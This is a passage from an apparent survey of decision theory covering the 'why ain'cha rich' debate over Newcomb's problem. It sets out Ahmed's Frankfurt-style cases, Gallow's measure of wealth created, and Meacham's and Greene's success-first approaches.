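The opportunity defence suggests a different standard, on which people's winnings are comparable if they had the same opportunities. Two-boxers say they never had the opportunity to get a million, and "opportunity" sounds like an everyday word that doesn't depend on any theory. Ahmed tests this with examples from the debate about free will.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised the first of these in 1969 to refute the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. A man called Black wants Jones to act in a certain way and is ready to force him, but Jones does so on his own and Black never interferes. Frankfurt thought Jones was responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Ahmed sets responsibility aside at first and asks only what Jones had the opportunity to do.

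In all four of Ahmed's cases, Jones must press a button marked "M" or one marked "O". Black has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a certain pattern of activity. Jones never decides to press "M" unless this pattern has occurred in the previous few seconds, but the pattern can occur without his pressing "M". In fact, the pattern never occurs, Black does nothing, and Jones presses "O", as he always meant to. The cases differ in what the buttons do and in what Black would have done if the chip had detected the pattern. The first three are set in the 2008 US presidential election.

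| Case | What the buttons do | What Black would have done | Jones's opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **F1** | "M" votes for McCain, "O" for Obama | Made Jones choose "O" | He could not vote for McCain |
| **F2** | The same | Nothing | He could vote for McCain |
| **F3** | The same | Reset the machine so that both buttons vote for Obama | He could press "M", but not vote for McCain |
| **F4** | "O" pays $1,000, "M" pays nothing | Reset the machine so that both buttons pay an extra $1,000,000 | He could press "M", but not without getting $1,000,000 |

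The verdicts on F3 come from comparing it with F1 and F2. Black stands ready to prevent a vote for McCain, as in F1, but nobody stands ready to prevent Jones from pressing "M", as in F2. F4 has the same arrangement, except that money replaces the votes and Jones now knows about Black's plan.

F4 is a version of Newcomb's problem in which pressing "M" is one-boxing and pressing "O" is two-boxing. Pressing "O" pays $1,000 more whether or not the chip has detected the pattern, so CDT recommends it. EDT recommends "M" as long as Jones thinks fewer than 99.9% of the people who press "O" have shown the pattern.

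Jones presses "O" and gets $1,000. Suppose he defends himself by saying that he never had the opportunity to get a million. Ahmed answers that he could have pressed "M", and that he could not have pressed "M" without getting a million, so he could have got a million. The inference is valid even in the weakest standard logic of possibility. If we write ◇ for "Jones has the opportunity to bring it about that" and □ for "Jones cannot avoid its being true that", then

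□(he presses "M" → he gets $1,000,000) and ◇(he presses "M") together imply ◇(he gets $1,000,000).

Ahmed concludes only that if Black's readiness to intervene takes away Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain in F1, then the opportunity defence fails in F4.

#### Three objections

A two-boxer may deny that Jones could have pressed "M", given that the pattern had not occurred. Ahmed replies that perhaps only outside interference takes away opportunities, a view Ahmed finds in Daniel Dennett's work, and nobody interfered with Jones. Jones could also have waited, and the pattern might have occurred later.

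Ahmed adds that the pattern doesn't have to be strictly necessary. Let *p* be the chance that it occurs if Jones is going to press "M", and *q* the chance that it occurs if he is going to press "O". Pressing "M" pays more on average as long as *q* is less than *p* − 0.001. If *p* is very high but below 1, Jones might press "M" and get nothing, but Ahmed denies that this is a real opportunity. Suppose Black locks Jones in a room with a combination lock that has 100 million settings. Jones might hit on the right combination, but nobody would seriously say that he has the opportunity to leave. Ahmed thinks a chancy version of F4 may even be feasible, because a brain-scanning experiment published in 2008 found activity that helped predict which of two buttons people would press about seven seconds later.

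Someone may also object that F4 isn't Newcomb's problem because Jones has a third option, to wait before pressing anything. CDT might recommend waiting in the hope that the pattern will occur. Ahmed replies that followers of CDT will then either wait for ever and get nothing or give up and take the $1,000, so they still end up poorer. And if the pattern occurs only just before a choice, putting off the choice doesn't make the pattern more likely.

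The most important objection relies on a definition of opportunity in terms of standard counterfactuals. On this definition, Jones has the opportunity to get something if and only if he has an option that would get it for him if he took it, with everything his choice doesn't influence held fixed. The chip detected nothing, so Jones would have got nothing by pressing "M" and had no opportunity to get the million. Ahmed accepts this but applies the same definition to F1. Black wasn't intervening there either, so if Jones had chosen to vote for McCain, he would have succeeded. Anyone who adopts the definition therefore has to say that Jones could have voted for McCain all along.

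Frankfurt's followers must therefore mean something else by "opportunity". Ahmed suggests they may be using the same definition but with Horgan's backtracking counterfactuals. On this reading, if Jones had chosen McCain, the pattern would have occurred first, and Black would have stopped him.

"Opportunity", then, like Horgan's "power", has the same two readings as "makes a difference". Two-boxers with empty boxes never had the opportunity to get a million on the standard reading, but on the backtracking reading they had it and didn't take it.

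#### What the Frankfurt cases cost two-boxers

The argument is still a problem for two-boxers, because we naturally say that Jones couldn't have voted for McCain in F1. But that judgement may depend on which moment we have in mind. Before the pattern was due, Jones could not have begun to turn towards McCain without alerting Black. This is an ordinary, non-backtracking counterfactual. In the last seconds before he voted, the chip had found nothing and Black was standing by. A two-boxer can say that Jones lacked the opportunity to vote for McCain over the episode as a whole, but had it at the very end.

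She would then have to say similarly that, in F4, Jones had an opportunity over the whole episode to get the million, because his thoughts could have produced the pattern, but had lost that opportunity by the time he pressed "O". This is a real concession, but Neal's version of Newcomb's problem requires the agent to deliberate after the predictor has filled the box, so that her thinking can't influence the prediction, whereas Jones may be deliberating while the chip is still scanning him. Ahmed could remove this difference by moving the pattern to a time before Jones has heard about the buttons. But if Black had checked for it years before, found nothing and gone home, it would no longer seem that Black was stopping Jones from voting as he liked.

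Ahmed also asks whether lacking an opportunity in the standard sense is always an excuse. In a case from William MacAskill, if the predictor foresaw one-boxing, the opaque box contains a wish that will save a million terminally ill children. The transparent box contains a stick of gum. Ahmed is inclined to one-box and thinks it reasonable to blame a two-boxer for betting with other people's lives. A two-boxer can reply that the children's fate was already settled. She might still criticize the character of someone who cared about gum at such a moment, but that wouldn't make him responsible for the deaths.

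### Counting only the wealth people create

Gallow's two-boxer doesn't want to deny that rational choice has any connection with riches. Chloe therefore looks for a way to compare long-run winnings that doesn't credit people for the boxes they happened to face. She uses the formula

CER(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) × value(A in K),

where K runs over the dependency hypotheses. CER(A | B) is the average return of option A in the long run that someone who chooses B can expect to face. The $991,000 that one-boxers would have averaged by taking both boxes from a 99% accurate predictor is an example, with A as two-boxing and B as one-boxing.

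Erica thinks that choosing A is irrational if the alternative does better in *its own* long run, that is, if CER(not A | not A) is greater than CER(A | A). Chloe first proposes that choosing A is irrational if the alternative would do better in *A's* long run, that is, if CER(not A | A) is greater than CER(A | A). In either long run in Newcomb's problem, two-boxing does $1,000 better than one-boxing, so one-boxing is irrational by Chloe's test.

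#### The door game

Erica refutes the proposal with a game in which contestants choose between a black door and a white door. A predictor who is 80% accurate has put $100 behind the door it expects them *not* to choose. In the long run faced by someone who chooses black,

CER(black | black) = 0.2 × $100 = $20

CER(white | black) = 0.8 × $100 = $80.

Choosing black is therefore irrational. The doors are symmetrical, so choosing white is irrational too, and the contestant has no rational option. Chloe could accept that result but would rather not.

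Chloe next tries comparing *strategies*, which may leave the choice partly to chance. If she picks each door half the time, the money will be behind each door half the time. She calculates that every strategy would average $50 in that long run, so no other strategy seems to do better. Erica points out that the predictor foresees each pick, not just the strategy, so Chloe will find the money only 20% of the time and will average $20. The $50 figure assumes that Chloe's picks are unpredictable, which she knows is false.

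Another game shows what is wrong with that. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a 90% accurate predictor expected the contestant to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The two envelopes look equally good to Chloe when she is seven-eighths likely to take X, because X then has a 20% chance of containing $100. If she follows this strategy, she actually averages

7/8 × $10 + 1/8 × $20 = $11.25,

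while Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe can't say that she did as well as anyone could have with the envelopes she faced, since she too would have averaged $20 by always taking Y.

#### Earnings and inheritances

Chloe's final proposal lets each person keep her own long run but measures something other than her total. The wealth that an option creates is

CER(A | A) − CER(not A | A),

the difference between what it pays on average and what the alternative would have paid in the same long run. A choice between two options is irrational if the other one creates more wealth, or destroys less. The figures for Newcomb's problem below assume a 90% accurate predictor, as Gallow does.

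| | Average winnings | What the alternative would have averaged | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| **Two-boxing** | $101,000 | $100,000 | +$1,000 |
| **Either door** | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| **Envelope X** | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| **Envelope Y** | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Two-boxing is rational by this test. Choosing either door is also rational, because both doors destroy the same amount. In the envelope game, Chloe has to take X, although she will average only half as much as Erica.

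When Erica asks why Chloe isn't rich, Chloe can now answer that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they have. She compares Erica to an heir whose large fortune doesn't show that his investments were wise. To judge the investments, we need to know how large the fortune would have been without them.

Erica asks why they can't compare how much each fortune changed, since hers rose by a million. Chloe describes a variant in which the predictor pays the contents of the opaque box into the contestant's bank account a day early, and the contestant then decides whether to take the visible $1,000. Erica leaves it and her fortune stays the same, while Chloe takes it and becomes $1,000 richer. They agree that the variant doesn't differ from the original in any important way, so a before-and-after measure that favours Erica in the original and Chloe in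 the variant can't be right.

This is a good argument against the before-and-after measure, but it doesn't show that Erica created no wealth. She says she gave up the thousand to get a long run with a million in nine boxes out of ten. Chloe replies that the predictor could have made all its predictions before the first round, so nothing Erica did brought her that long run. Erica agrees that she didn't *cause* it, but she thinks leaving the thousand behind was *evidence* of the million, and that this is enough to give her the credit.

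They stop there because they have returned to the two readings of "makes a difference". Chloe's formula subtracts what the alternative would have paid in the same dependency hypothesis, so it counts only the wealth that people cause. If evidence is enough to make a difference, Erica's choice created $900,000 − $101,000 = $799,000. The proposal shows that a two-boxer can systematically connect rationality with riches. But she must then defend taking envelope X, which even some followers of CDT will find hard to accept.

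### Success across many problems

All these standards compare people in one problem at a time. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a broader standard. If one theory's followers can expect to be *generally* richer than another's, that seems to be some reason to prefer their theory. Greene argues that EDT fails this standard because its followers end up as poor as CDT's when both boxes are transparent.

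A general comparison needs a way to weigh problems against each other. Followers of EDT average $979,000 more than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, but $2,000 less in Wells's Newcomb Coin Toss. In a world with only these two problems, followers of CDT will be richer overall if people face at least 490 Newcomb Coin Tosses for every Newcomb's problem. It would be strange if the rational way to choose depended on that ratio.

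Meacham shows that the result also depends on whether we accept Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's principle, which excuses bad outcomes that arise only for people who can't bind themselves. In their main example, which has no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. One more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so by both CDT and EDT she should accept each piece, and she ends up with −9. If she could bind herself in advance, she would stop after some finite number and stay in Eden.

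If we accept the principle, EDT's failure with transparent boxes is excusable, because a follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to one box before looking. CDT's failure in Newcomb's problem is harder to excuse. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, she could not influence it by committing herself, and a follower of CDT would still take both boxes. The principle therefore favours EDT in the general comparison. Meacham rejects the principle, and without it the winnings count against both theories.

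#### Greene's "success-first" theories

Greene draws a more positive conclusion and looks for a theory whose followers do well with both kinds of box. False beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, and Greene finds it odd to treat rationality as another obstacle. Greene's experiments therefore vary the *decision theory* instead of the act, and start when a person could adopt the theory.

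If an agent adopts a theory before the prediction and that theory recommends one-boxing, adopting it causes the predictor to fill the box. The best theory in this experiment therefore recommends one-boxing, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. It also lets Susan smoke, because following a theory that recommends abstaining wouldn't prevent the lesion. So Greene can one-box without treating symptoms as influences.

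Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Greene excludes problems that reward or punish people for following a particular theory. Newcomb's problem is not excluded by this rule. But Greene also excludes problems in which the prediction is made before the agent's birth, since the agent's theory could not have influenced it. Such a problem would test whatever produced the agent. This second rule excludes the case that Meacham uses against followers of CDT who can bind themselves.

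Greene finds none of the existing theories of this kind fully satisfactory.

- David Gauthier recommends acting on a plan that was the best one to adopt at some earlier time, but doesn't specify the time. If it falls after the prediction, the best plan is to take both boxes.
- Edward McClennen recommends keeping the resolutions one has actually made. This is no help to an agent who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are in front of her.
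- Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory recommends the strategy that the agent would have chosen from the standpoint of her initial credences, before she had any evidence. Greene imagines a prediction made at noon on 1 July 2017. On a causal reading, the best strategy depends on whether the agent is located before or after that moment, and someone with no evidence at all has no sensible way to assign a probability to either.

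Greene thinks that FDT may avoid this last difficulty because it doesn't rely on causes or times.

The success-first approach still relies on difference making, since it considers the causal difference that a person's *theory* makes. Sjölander's policy-maker makes much the same calculation. Two-boxers can accept the result but deny that an act is rational just because it was once worth adopting a theory that recommends it. Greene's main support for inferring that the act is rational is the idea that rationality shouldn't be a hindrance, but a two-boxer who expects predictors to enrich the irrational has already rejected that idea.

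Average winnings depend partly on what a person would have done in situations that never arose. Greene's position has an advantage over EDT here, because a success-first theory takes those situations into account when it gives advice and EDT does not. Weatherson therefore leaves open whether defenders of success-first theories may use the "why ain'cha rich" argument. They would still have to specify which problems belong in the comparison, since Greene suspects that no theory does best in every problem that passes the test.
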